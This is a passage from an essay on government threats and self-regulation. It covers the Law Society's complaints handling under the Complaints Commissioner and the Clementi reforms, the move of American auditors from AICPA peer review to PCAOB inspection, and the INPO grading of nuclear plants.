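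In May 2006 she rejected the plan for 2006/07 because it left out some of her targets and its goals for improvement were too low, and she imposed a penalty of £250,000. The Society submitted a revised plan in July. She accepted it and reduced the penalty to £220,000 because the Society had co-operated. In June 2008 she imposed a second penalty, of £275,000, for the plan covering 2008/09. After months of negotiation, she and the Society announced in March 2009 that it would spend the same amount on improving how solicitors treated their clients.

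Both penalties punished the Society for its promises rather than its performance. Manzoor wrote that it also missed commitments at other times, but that she preferred to give it another chance. She used her strongest power sparingly, and the sums were small. The second penalty was less than 1 per cent of the complaints operation's annual budget, which was about £36 million at one point during her time in office. Shared among the 96,757 solicitors the Department for Constitutional Affairs counted in 2004, the penalty would have cost each of them less than £3. The financial loss alone can hardly explain the improvement. The embarrassment of a public penalty, regular audits and monthly meetings with the Commissioner's office probably mattered more.

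The second settlement also gives a rare view of individual law firms. The Society offered free advice to the 288 firms whose clients had contacted the Legal Complaints Service most often, and 147 accepted. It reported that a letter about their record was often enough to make firms act, and that many had not known they had a problem because they had nothing to compare themselves with. About 20 per cent of the firms contacted held firm-wide quality accreditations. The Society concluded that some of these firms were hiding behind them, a clear example of symbolic compliance.

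Solicitors had responded similarly to the Society's own Rule 15, which required every firm to have a complaints procedure and to tell clients about it. Richard Moorhead, a law professor whom Clementi quoted, found that a sizeable proportion of the profession derided or misunderstood the rule. Some firms ignored it, and others complied by sending clients long, incomprehensible letters.

Free-riding helps to explain this. Solicitors paid for the complaints system mainly through their annual fees, and the Law Society had only partly introduced charges for solicitors at fault. A firm that generated many complaints therefore passed much of the cost on to careful firms. The government was threatening the Society, but the complaints arose in thousands of offices, and no single firm could do much to prevent the appointment of a Commissioner.

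### How much credit the Commissioner deserves

The Commissioner, Manzoor, was reporting on her own success when she published these figures. She had described the Society's failures in 2003, when she was Ombudsman, and as Commissioner she then set its targets and judged whether it had met them. In her final year she marked it generously, though the shortfalls were trivial. She counted a target of closing 87 per cent of cases within six months as met when the Society reported 86 per cent, and a target of 3,445 open cases as met when there were 3,450.

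A more serious problem is that the mix of complaints became easier to handle. Manzoor acknowledged that she could set a higher target for speed in 2009 because the Legal Complaints Service was by then receiving a more straightforward mix. Part of the improvement in speed therefore came from easier complaints, though her report gives no estimate of how much.

The Law Society disputed the 2008 penalty, but its objection supports Manzoor's figures. In an article titled *An A-Grade Service*, Hudson, the Society's chief executive, compared the decision to giving detention to a pupil whose marks were rising. Shamit Saggar, who chaired the board of the Legal Complaints Service, told the Law Gazette that the penalty was "completely unjustified" and that consumer groups had recognised the service's progress. Manzoor had justified the penalty by accusing the service of wanting to stay "within a comfort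 zone" and of committing itself to only some of her targets. Both sides agreed that complaints handling had improved, but they disagreed about how much more the Society should promise and who deserved the credit.

The figures also start too late to show the threat's effect. They begin in March 2004, a month after the appointment and six months after the announcement. A proper test would compare them with figures from 1999 and the summer of 2003. Instead there are reports from successive Ombudsmen that performance was poor and getting worse, along with the missed government targets. These show that the reserve power did not solve the problem while it was unused, but performance might have been even worse without it.

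Some improvement came before the Commissioner had set any targets. Clementi noted that Manzoor, in her Ombudsman's report for 2003/04, had already found the Society dealing with more cases, although she still had concerns about quality. He linked the increase to the creation of the Consumer Complaints Service. The announcement of September 2003 may have prompted that reorganisation, in which case the threat had an effect once the government had named a person and a date. But Clementi's review had begun two months before the announcement, and it was a much greater threat to the Society because it could have led the government to take away all of its regulatory powers.

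The later years help to separate the two explanations. In December 2004 Clementi recommended that the profession lose complaints handling altogether, and the government accepted this in its white paper of October 2005. From then on, good performance could not save the Society's complaints office, so if the Society had been improving only to keep that office, it would have had no reason to keep trying. But the number of cases more than 18 months old fell from 338 to 39 between March 2006 and March 2007. This suggests that by then the Commissioner's powers were having more effect than the threat of further legislation.

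The Society still had other reasons to perform well. The white paper proposed letting professional bodies keep day-to-day regulation only if they met a new regulator's standards, so a collapse in complaints handling could have weakened the Society's case for keeping that role. Solicitors also cared about their reputation. When Manzoor asked several large City law firms to help her set up an advisory board, all of them offered partners' time. She understood from them that poor complaints handling was hurting the whole profession.

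The evidence suggests that the unused power achieved little, the announcement began to change the Society's behaviour, and most of the measurable improvement came after the Commissioner took office. Direct supervision therefore has a better record here than the threat of it. But the Commissioner's targets, audits, publicity and penalties all arrived together, so the figures cannot show which mattered most.

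### Barristers under the same threat

The reserve power also covered barristers. The Lord Chancellor could have had a commissioner oversee complaint handling at the Bar Council, which represented and regulated barristers, but he never did. If the Bar handled complaints well under the same threat, the threat may have worked there and failed only with the Law Society.

The Bar's system appeared more independent. A lay Complaints Commissioner appointed by the Bar Council considered complaints first and could dismiss those he thought unfounded. He referred the rest to a committee of mostly barristers, which could dismiss a complaint only if its lay members agreed. In her response to Clementi's review, Manzoor acknowledged that some professional bodies had a satisfactory record. The Bar Council argued that other bodies' failures did not justify imposing change on it.

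Clementi's own evidence was more mixed. More than a third of people who complained to the Bar Council appealed to the Ombudsman, a much higher rate than for complaints about solicitors, and the proportion had been rising for four years. But most of these appeals failed, and Clementi accepted that litigation always produces disappointed losers.

The comparison with solicitors is weak because the Bar had a much easier job. In 2004 there were 11,564 barristers in independent practice and 75,079 solicitors in private practice. Most clients reached a barrister through a solicitor, who could judge the barrister's work and dealt with the client day to day. A committee of volunteers could cope with the resulting complaints, while the Law Society needed hundreds of staff. The Bar might have had a satisfactory record without any threat. Its record does show that the reserve power did not inevitably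 lead ministers to intervene, and that a body with a manageable task could avoid intervention.

A comparison within the solicitors' profession is more informative. In March 2001 the Office of Fair Trading, the competition authority, reported that several of the legal professions' rules might unduly restrict competition and recommended applying competition law to them in full. According to the Department for Constitutional Affairs, the Law Society and the Bar afterwards removed their restrictions on comparing fees, and the Bar allowed some clients to approach barristers directly.

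So the Law Society did respond to official pressure in the same years that it failed to fix its complaints system. This is probably because a professional body can change a rule by passing a resolution, but to clear a backlog it has to recruit staff, manage them and close thousands of cases. Commercial pressure may also have encouraged the rule changes, since Clementi found the Law Society strongly in favour of liberalising legal practice. Officials who judged the profession by its rule book in 2002 would have overlooked the delays that clients still faced.

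### Why Clementi took complaints away from lawyers

Clementi based his main recommendation on the need for public trust rather than on the Law Society's poor record. He rejected leaving complaints with the professional bodies under better supervision because that would not solve the problem of trust. The new Consumer Complaints Service seemed faster than its predecessor, but it was no more independent, and he doubted that the public would have any more confidence in its decisions.

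His other reasons were practical. Clients often could not tell whether a solicitor or a barrister had caused their problem, so they did not know where to complain. Two bodies with different procedures could reach different results in the same dispute. Clementi also wanted to let different kinds of lawyers work together in one business, which would have made it even harder to divide complaints by profession. Consultants estimated that a single complaints office would cost about £23 million a year, compared with £29 million for the existing system, but he said cost had not driven his decision.

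He also applied this reasoning to the Bar, because an exception would have undermined each of these aims. Manzoor agreed and argued that nobody should see the change as a penalty for failure. The Bar had avoided a Commissioner but would now lose complaints handling along with the Law Society. That may have been fair to clients, but it weakens later threats, which work only if their targets believe that improvement will prevent state intervention.

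The professional bodies could compensate clients for poor service, but separate tribunals decided whether a lawyer had committed serious misconduct. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal could fine or suspend a solicitor. The Law Society provided most of the tribunal's funding and brought most of its cases, but the Master of the Rolls, a senior judge, appointed its members. Two solicitors and one lay person normally heard each case in public, and either side could appeal to the High Court.

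Clementi heard few serious criticisms of this system and found that it worked "reasonably well". He proposed only modest changes, such as annual reports by the tribunals on their powers and cases. He added that serious defects would probably already have led to legal challenges under human rights law. The part of self-regulation that he left largely alone was thus the part over which the Law Society had less control. Its independence and the possibility of appeal did not depend on what ministers said about complaints, so it should not be counted as a success for threats.

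For the rest of legal regulation, Clementi considered giving all the work to a single new authority. He preferred to leave everyday regulation to the professional bodies, but to place an oversight regulator above them and make them separate regulation from lobbying for their members. He estimated that this design would cost slightly more to run, at about £50.5 million a year against £47 million, but thought it would be less risky to introduce.

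### From the 2007 Act to the 2026 review

The Legal Services Act 2007 largely followed Clementi's plan. It created the Legal Services Board to supervise the regulators of every branch of the profession, and the Office for Legal Complaints to take over clients' complaints about lawyers. It also required the professional bodies to keep regulation separate from representation. The Board became fully operational in January 2010, and the Complaints Commissioner's office closed that March.

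The Law Society had begun to adapt well before the Act. In January 2006, three months after the white paper, it split into three parts, each with its own chief executive. The Society continued to represent solicitors, the Legal Complaints Service dealt with poor service, and what became the Solicitors Regulation Authority dealt with rules and conduct. By then the government had accepted Clementi's recommendations, so the split was mainly preparation for a law the Society expected, not an attempt to prevent one.

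After the Act, the state still regulated solicitors only indirectly. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which had grown out of the Law Society, continued to write the rules and supervise firms, while the Board approved rule changes, set standards and could take enforcement action against the Authority. The Act therefore replaced occasional threats from ministers with a permanent supervisor that could make threats itself. The Commissioner, with about 20 staff, had supervised one organisation's handling of complaints, whereas the Board had to oversee several regulators and pursue many statutory objectives, including competition and the rule of law.

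In July 2026 Richard Lloyd, a former head of the consumer group Which?, concluded in the UK government's *The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review* (2026) that the Board had "lost its way" in recent years. His independent review found that it had spread its work across too many subjects and that its oversight had fallen short of what the government and Parliament could reasonably expect. As a result, clients had less protection than they might have had.

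Lloyd was especially critical of how the Board assessed the regulators below it. The Board measured timeliness, governance and adherence to standards, among other things, and a regulator could do well on all of these without reducing harm to clients. He heard concerns that the Board's ratings had understated the seriousness of emerging weaknesses at the Solicitors Regulation Authority. The Board had noticed some of these weaknesses but had not signalled how large the problem was. Some of those he consulted thought the Board had then moved abruptly from reassurance to its strongest enforcement powers, when earlier and more gradual pressure might have worked better.

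The collapse of PM Law Group, a group of law firms, soon provided another example. *SRA review lays bare missed opportunities to act earlier on PM Law* (Rose, 2026) reports that a review in September 2026 found the Authority had the information and the opportunity to act against the group long before it failed. An oversight regulator can face the same difficulty that the state faced before it. The Board had legal powers over the Authority, much as the Lord Chancellor once had over the Law Society, but it still had to recognise a problem and be willing to act in time.

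The review was not allowed to consider whether the Board should continue to exist. Lloyd instead proposed immediate changes to the Board's work and a wider Ministry of Justice review of legal regulation. That review would produce a new framework by 2029 for the next Parliament to implement. He warned the regulators not to postpone improvements while waiting for it.

In November 2026 the ministry and the Board accepted all his recommendations. However, *Mixed response to government review of legal services regulation* (Rose, 2026) reports that the ministry said it could not yet commit to the 2029 timetable, and that the Bar Council opposed any move to a single regulator. Two weeks later the House of Commons justice committee agreed that the system needed fundamental review. *Justice committee backs major legal regulation reform* (Rose, 2026) reports that the committee's members described the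 Board as an "underpowered oversight regulator" trying to hold eight separate regulators to account, and suggested that a single regulator could simplify the system. The eight regulators now know that the government may replace them, but they don't know when, or whether performing better would prevent it.

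## American auditors before and after Enron

American auditors had twenty-five years of warnings before the government acted, compared with about five for the Law Society. Congress considered regulating auditors in the 1970s, and their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), built a system of self-regulation to prevent this. The system lasted until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Researchers have studied both this private system and the public one that replaced it, so there is more evidence about auditors' conduct than about solicitors'.

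An auditor checks a company's financial statements and tells investors whether they can rely on them. The company pays the auditor and can hire another, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. After the crash of 1929, a Senate committee considered giving this work to government auditors. Colonel Arthur Carter, speaking for the accountants, proposed that companies hire independent auditors instead. He replied "Our conscience" when Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the auditors.

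Congress accepted Carter's proposal, and the SEC left auditing standards to the profession. In 1938, managers at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, were found to have hidden a theft by overstating the company's inventory and its customers' debts by about $20 million. Price Waterhouse had missed the fraud because its auditors had not inspected the inventory or asked customers to confirm what they owed. The profession made both checks compulsory while the SEC was still investigating. *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a speech by a member of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which now inspects auditors, recounts this history and adds that the profession left a harder problem alone, since managers could still influence what their auditors examined. Like the English legal bodies, the accountants could change a rule quickly when officials were watching.

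### The threat of the 1970s

The Penn Central railway's 1970 bankruptcy was the largest in America since the 1930s, and a huge fraud at Equity Funding came to light in 1973. Congress also learned that many companies had bribed foreign officials without their auditors noticing. When the SEC investigated Peat Marwick Mitchell, Penn Central's auditor, it found many signs in the firm's working papers that clients were deceiving investors.

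Two congressional inquiries followed. A House subcommittee under John Moss reported in 1976, and that December the staff of Senator Lee Metcalf's Subcommittee on Reports, Accounting and Management published a study called *The Accounting Establishment*. The subcommittee's *Summary of The Accounting Establishment* (1976) identifies this establishment as mainly the eight largest accounting firms, some professional and business groups, and a few federal agencies, above all the SEC. Both inquiries recommended that the SEC take over setting accounting standards, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*. Metcalf's staff also wanted a federal agency to inspect auditors, according to *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a review of 47 studies of audit regulation.

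At Metcalf's hearings in spring 1977, the profession promised to reform itself and the SEC promised to supervise. In September the AICPA created a division for accounting firms, with a section for those that audited public companies and an outside board to oversee it. In November Metcalf's subcommittee agreed to give the arrangement a chance.

Moss was less patient, and at hearings in early 1978 he repeated that he would introduce legislation unless the profession produced persuasive evidence that it was improving audits. On 16 June he and four colleagues introduced a bill that would have required auditors of public companies to register with a new disciplinary body under the SEC. Moss modelled the body on the securities dealers' own association, so the bill still fell well short of direct state regulation.

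Two weeks later the SEC undercut him. Its *Report to Congress on the Accounting Profession and the Commission's Oversight Role* (1978) said that the commissioners were "not wholly satisfied" but that the profession's efforts showed enough promise to continue. The commissioners based this judgment mainly on the creation of the new section nine months earlier, and they had little evidence yet on whether audits had improved.

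That November, in a speech published by the SEC, commissioner Roberta Karmel told an audience of accountants that the prospects for federal legislation were "dubious". She explained that the public distrusted the professions but had no more faith in the government, and that new regulation had become unpopular. She still urged the accountants to improve. Metcalf had died by then, Moss left Congress at the end of the year, and neither subcommittee's work led to a statute.

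The SEC was firmer about audit committees, which are groups of independent directors that a company's auditors can report to instead of its managers. The New York Stock Exchange, at the SEC's suggestion, required listed companies to have one by 30 June 1978. The SEC also told Congress that it already had the authority to impose audit committees and was prepared to use it if private efforts were too slow. The SEC had named the change it wanted and could carry out its threat without a vote in Congress. Moss, by contrast, had asked for persuasive evidence of improvement, a standard that the profession, the SEC and Congress could each interpret differently.

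### How the auditors inspected one another

The new SEC Practice Section was part of the AICPA, not the SEC. By 2001 it had about 1,200 member firms, which audited some 17,000 public companies. Members had to periodically change the partner in charge of each audit, have a second partner check the work before the firm issued its opinion, and report lawsuits that alleged a failed audit. They also had to undergo a peer review every three years.

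In a peer review, other accountants examined whether the firm had adequate procedures for controlling audit quality and followed them. They tested this by reading the working papers from a selection of audits. They then gave an unmodified (clean), modified or adverse opinion, and the section kept the results in a public file. A firm could ask the AICPA or an association of firms to assemble the review team, but more than 90 per cent chose another accounting firm instead. The reviewed firm hired and paid its reviewer, much as companies hired their auditors.

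The Public Oversight Board monitored all this. Its five members came from outside auditing practice and included former regulators and business leaders. They could appoint their successors, set their own budget and criticise the section in public, but the section's member firms funded the Board through their dues. In 1978 the SEC observed that the AICPA had given the Board no direct authority over the section and that the Board had not asked for any.

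Sanctions were weak. The AICPA's most severe penalty was expulsion from membership, and in the early years a firm did not have to belong to the section to audit public companies. Charles Bowsher, the Board's last chairman, described other gaps to a Senate committee in March 2002. A separate committee of the section looked into alleged audit failures, but it normally saw neither the working papers nor the people who had done the audit. No part of the system could compel testimony. The AICPA postponed disciplinary cases while lawsuits or official investigations were under way, often for years. Peer reviewers did not examine audits that were in litigation or under investigation, which were the ones most likely to have gone wrong.

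Officials had noticed several of these weaknesses at the start. John Burton, a former SEC chief accountant, warned Congress in 1978 that people would probably see peer review as "mutual back scratching". Karmel objected that reviewed firms could choose their reviewers and keep some audits out of the review. The SEC let the system go ahead despite defects it had identified, hoping the profession would correct them later.

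### A second threat, and compulsory review

Small firms had less to gain from the system and resented its cost. Eighteen partners and senior members of small and medium-sized firms sued the AICPA in January 1978 over how it had set up the division, and lost. But membership was voluntary, and according to Löhlein the programme never attracted a critical mass of firms. Firms that stayed out could free-ride on those that accepted review.

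In the 1980s another series of frauds and failures revived the question of whether review should be compulsory. Large firms wanted the AICPA to require it, but small firms were opposed. The SEC then threatened to start a government inspection programme if the profession kept refusing. The AICPA's leaders campaigned for compulsory review, which members rejected in a first vote but approved in January 1988. From 1989 firms with public clients had to join the SEC Practice Section.

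This is the clearest case of a threat working in the auditors' history. The SEC named a single change and could see whether the profession had made it. The threat also gave the AICPA's leaders an argument to use against reluctant members, which helped to overcome free-riding. However, the SEC had asked for reviews of more firms rather than stricter reviews. After 1988 more firms underwent reviews, but most could still choose their reviewers.

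### Twenty-five years of clean reports

Peer review changed how firms worked. Bowsher, who wanted Congress to replace the system, still told senators that the early reviews had led to substantive improvements in quality control at large and small firms. Reviewers also listed fewer faults over time. In studies that Löhlein collected, clean reports averaged 3.06 weaknesses each between 1980 and 1986, and 1.04 between 1997 and 2003. Firms may have improved, or they may have learned what reviewers looked for.

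Peer review looked demanding on paper, but many auditors suspected that compliance was often symbolic. In one survey, more than a third of the reviewed firms in the AICPA's division called the process more "cosmetic" than "substantial", as did almost two-thirds of firms in a parallel programme for other AICPA members. In another survey, by Russell and Armitage (2006), almost half of firms admitted working on the selected files before handing them to the reviewer. A fifth had been able to choose which audit the reviewer would examine, and most of these picked a safe one. Firms also said that a review every three years left two years in which they could do substandard work.

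The strongest evidence against peer review is that, according to the PCAOB speech, no major accounting firm received an adverse or qualified report in 25 years. Reviewers did sometimes fail small firms. But the few large firms audited most of the biggest companies and reviewed one another, so a firm that criticised a rival could expect that rival to review it in turn. Reviewers also accepted too readily that any faults they found were isolated.

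Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, audited both Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Deloitte & Touche reviewed Andersen and gave it a clean report after Enron had revealed its accounting errors. The reviewers judged Andersen's overall quality controls and did not examine audits under investigation, so the report did not necessarily contradict the news about Enron. But investors could reasonably have expected a clean report to mean more.

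### The fight over consulting in 2000

By the end of the 1990s, the large firms earned much of their income from consulting, often for companies they also audited. An auditor who challenged a client's accounts might now lose a consulting contract as well as the audit. The SEC had raised this problem in its 1978 report but given the profession more time to consider it.

Early in 2000 the SEC wanted the Public Oversight Board to conduct special reviews of whether the large firms were obeying independence rules. On 3 May the SEC Practice Section told the Board that it would not pay for them. According to the Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), the five largest firms then agreed to more limited reviews, but after 21 months the Board had still been unable to conduct them. The report adds that talks over a formal charter for the Board lasted more than a year because the AICPA and the firms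 objected. The charter that took effect in February 2001 gave the Board wider duties but also capped its funding, initially at $5.2 million.

In June 2000 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, proposed to ban much of this consulting. The AICPA and three of the five largest firms, including Andersen, lobbied hard against the ban, and members of Congress wrote to Levitt in their support. Levitt later wrote that opponents in Congress had threatened the SEC's funding. That November the SEC accepted a compromise that let auditors keep designing clients' financial computer systems, under certain conditions, and do some of their internal auditing. It also required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors. Enron then disclosed that in 2000 it had paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work.

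The firms responded to a specific threat from Levitt, a determined official, by weakening it. They had good reason to expect this to work, because Levitt needed political support that they could take away. They also had little to fear from Congress. Bowsher recalled that when an expert panel recommended improvements to self-regulation in August 2000, neither its members nor the Board thought Congress was likely to create a statutory regulator.

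Enron's collapse changed the AICPA's position within weeks. On 1 February 2002 it announced that it would not oppose a law restricting auditors' work on clients' information technology and internal audits, the services over which it had fought Levitt. By then a law was likely whatever the profession did.

### The Oversight Board resigns and Congress acts

On 17 January 2002 Levitt's successor, Harvey Pitt, proposed a new private body, with a majority of public members, to discipline auditors and monitor their quality. The SEC had worked out the plan in private talks with the AICPA and the five largest firms, without including the Public Oversight Board, which had asked to take part. On 20 January the board's members voted unanimously to disband, comparing themselves to an auditor who resigns because the client has made the job impossible.

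The Board had supported self-regulation for 25 years, but in a white paper that March it called on Congress to end the voluntary system. It proposed an Independent Institute of Accountancy, a statutory body run by seven members whom the profession would have no part in choosing. Public companies would pay for it through compulsory fees, so that the firms could not withhold money as they had in 2000. The Institute's staff would review the largest firms every year, and it could compel witnesses to testify.

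Pitt was disappointed by the Board's decision and continued with his own plan. The SEC (2002) published its detailed proposal in July, citing the Board's "ineffectiveness" as one reason for change. It is uncertain whether Pitt and the firms hoped to forestall a stricter law, but their plan would have let the SEC reform the system without Congress.

*PCAOB Audit Regulation in a Historical Perspective* (Okajima 2018) traces the Sarbanes-Oxley Act through the congressional records. Members of Congress introduced more than thirty related bills within half a year, and the Senate banking committee held ten hearings. Most witnesses wanted a stronger independent body, but they disagreed about its form. Some wanted a private organisation like the stock exchanges' regulators, while the head of Congress's audit office wanted a government unit inside the SEC. A former SEC chairman thought the SEC simply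 needed more money. On 18 June the committee voted 17 to 4 for a bill that would create a new oversight board. A week later WorldCom admitted a fraud even larger than Enron's, and in July Congress passed the Act almost unanimously.

For auditors of public companies, the Act replaced peer review and the AICPA's auditing standards and disciplinary system with the PCAOB. The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Peer review continues for firms' audits of private companies.

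| | Peer review before 2002 | PCAOB inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the firm | Usually another accounting firm, chosen by the firm under review | The PCAOB's own staff |
| How often | Every three years | Every year for firms with more than 100 public clients, otherwise every three years |
| Who pays | The reviewed firm | Mainly public companies, through compulsory fees |
| Published result | An overall opinion | A list of faulty audits, with no overall grade |
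| Weaknesses in quality control | Part of the review report | Secret unless the firm fails to fix them within a year |
| Most severe sanction | Expulsion from the AICPA | Loss of the right to audit public companies |

The change in examiners immediately changed the results. James Turley, who then led Ernst & Young, recalled in the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* that the first inspection reports were "pretty ugly at all the firms". The large firms had never received a bad peer review, and they are unlikely to have all deteriorated at once, so peer reviewers had probably been missing or excusing serious faults. But the reports are not directly comparable, because inspectors listed faults in individual audits while peer reviewers judged the whole firm.

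### What researchers found when they compared the two systems

The research is more mixed than the history suggests. Hilary and Lennox (2005) studied peer reviews from 1997 to 2003 and found that audit firms gained clients after clean opinions and lost them after modified or adverse ones. They concluded that peer reviews gave the market credible information. They also found that reviewers were more likely to give a bad opinion to a direct competitor, with competition measured by the distance between the firms' offices. Löhlein treated this as evidence of bias, though a local rival may also know better where to look for problems.

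Lennox and Pittman (2010) repeated the test on PCAOB reports. Among firms inspected every three years, they found no significant relationship between whether inspectors had found no weaknesses, one or many and changes in the firm's number of clients. On this measure, clients learned more from the discredited private system than from its public replacement. Peer reviewers had given an overall verdict, while the PCAOB published a list of faults without one and kept its most general criticisms secret.

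Later studies conflict with this finding. Two found that clients were more likely to leave a firm after inspectors reported deficiencies. Offermanns and Peek (2011) found that the share prices of audit firms' clients moved about 29 per cent as much after 358 inspection reports published between 2005 and 2010 as they did after earnings announcements. Investors therefore seem to have noticed the reports, even if clients did not always change auditor.

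Lennox and Pittman also found a weakness in the old system, in that audit firms were more likely to change reviewers after a modified or adverse opinion. Anantharaman (2012) found that firms that chose their own reviewers received more favourable reports than firms whose review teams the AICPA had assembled. Clients could still learn something from peer reviews, because a firm that failed under such favourable conditions was probably bad.

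Reports can inform clients without improving audits, so other researchers looked for effects on the audits themselves. Several results favour peer review:

- Deis and Giroux (1992) compared small firms that audited Texas school districts, using a state agency's own checks of their work, and found that peer-reviewed firms did better audits.
- Rollins and Bremser (1997) found that reviewed firms were less likely to face SEC sanctions.
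- Krishnan and Schauer (2000) found that the clients of reviewed firms complied more fully with disclosure rules.
- Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009) found that firms with more weaknesses in their peer reviews were also more likely to face malpractice claims.

O'Keefe, King and Gaver (1994), however, found no significant link between peer review and compliance with accounting standards. The favourable comparisons also share a problem, because while review was voluntary, careful firms were probably more willing to volunteer and may already have been doing better audits.

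Studies of public inspection mostly report improvement. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that almost half of small audit firms left the public-company market between 2002 and 2004, and that the firms that left were of lower quality on average. Carcello, Hollingsworth and Mastrolia (2011) found that, among clients of the four largest firms, the accounting adjustments managers use to flatter profits declined after both the first and second inspections. Gramling, Krishnan and Zhang (2011) found that small firms whose inspection reports cited deficiencies became more likely to warn that a struggling client might not survive, but a later study found no such link.

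The main objection to these before-and-after comparisons is that much else changed at the same time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also banned most of the disputed consulting, strengthened audit committees and made many companies pay for an audit of their internal financial controls. This last reform may have had its own effects, since Congress's audit office reported in 2013 that companies exempt from it had corrected their accounts at a higher rate than companies that had to comply. Andersen's collapse must also have frightened the surviving firms, regardless of what the PCAOB did.

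Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, separated the effect of inspection from most of these changes. Foreign companies that sell shares in the United States must use auditors registered with the PCAOB, but some countries, including China, refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that clients might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' controls and allowed less manipulation of profits. The countries that refused inspectors may differ from the rest in other ways, but the companies in both groups were subject to American securities law.

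*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) uses the fact that the new regime reached companies at different dates, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once public oversight covered its auditor, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. The staggered dates make it harder to attribute this to a general change of mood after Enron. But the study measures investors' trust, which could rise without a matching improvement in audits.

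These two studies make a good case that public inspection added something peer review had not. Lamoreaux's result is also relevant to threats because it depends on whether inspectors could come. The threat of inspection seems to discipline auditors better than the threat of legislation did, probably because a firm cannot free-ride when inspectors examine its own audits.

### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

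In 2025 Congress came close to abolishing the PCAOB. A bill to move its work into the SEC within a year became part of President Trump's main budget package, which the House passed on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision broke the rule limiting such packages to budgetary matters. It would then have needed 60 votes, which its supporters almost certainly could not find, according to Flook's *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate* (2025). The Senate removed the provision.

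The SEC could still change the PCAOB's leaders. Erica Williams, who had chaired it since 2022, left in July 2025. On 30 January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner who had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, as chairman. He and two other new members took office on 10 February (Bramwell 2026, *Logothetis 'Deeply Honored' to Be Chosen to Lead PCAOB*). Another new member, Kyle Hauptman, joined in August (Hagy 2026, *PCAOB swears in new board member*).

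Critics of the PCAOB think it costs too much and punishes trivial faults. A former board member, writing for the Cato Institute in 2026, calculated that its budget had grown by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025, before a 9 per cent cut for 2026. About 27 per cent of its enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 concerned minor matters such as late forms. Inspectors had found more deficiencies in recent years while companies were correcting their accounts less often, which the writer took as a sign that inspectors were checking paperwork. That is possible, but tough inspections could also have reduced the need for corrections by making auditors more careful. The writer wanted Congress to move the PCAOB into the SEC or, failing that, the SEC to take over its enforcement work.

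The new leaders have changed several policies without waiting for Congress. In June 2026 they proposed to drop parts of a 2024 quality control standard, including a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that they planned to close the office that represented investors. The PCAOB still enforces its rules, and in November it created five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

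Logothetis also wants inspectors to concentrate on firms' quality control systems. In the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* he argued that oversight had been "largely reactive" and that this approach would help the board act earlier. Peer reviewers also concentrated on quality control systems, and they passed Andersen's. The PCAOB's inspectors are less likely to repeat that mistake, because they do not work for competing firms and the firms cannot choose them or cut off their pay. How well this works will depend largely on how many actual audits they still examine. The former board member would reduce the number for firms with effective systems, but Logothetis said in April that his approach could mean inspecting more, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026).

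## Industries that kept self-regulation after a threat

Solicitors and auditors both lost powers to the state, so studying only them would make threats look ineffective. A fairer sample also includes industries that the state threatened but left largely in charge of themselves. American nuclear operators, British newspapers and American internet companies all fit to some degree, but only the nuclear operators have a good record of lasting improvement.

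### How nuclear operators grade one another

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The president's commission of inquiry concluded that following the government's rules was not enough to make plants safe. It wanted stricter federal standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December 1979, two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to the National Academies, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered stricter rules in the early 1980s, while the industry began regulating training and management itself.

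The state left only part of the oversight of nuclear plants to the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) continued to license plants, inspect them and fine their owners, and INPO had no legal authority over anyone, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991). But in 1982 the NRC cut its special inspections of plant management from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO had begun similar and more comprehensive ones. An act of the same year directed the NRC to issue training requirements. The NRC instead relied on INPO to accredit training programmes, until a federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that the requirements had to be binding.

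The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how INPO's inspections worked in 2010. A team of about 20 visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, then a week or two writing up their findings and reviewing them with INPO's president. They watched staff respond to simulated events and, where possible, start up or shut down the reactor. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to aim for mere compliance.

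Each site then received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40 per cent of sites received a 1, slightly more received a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent received a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why immediately. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with the top grade.

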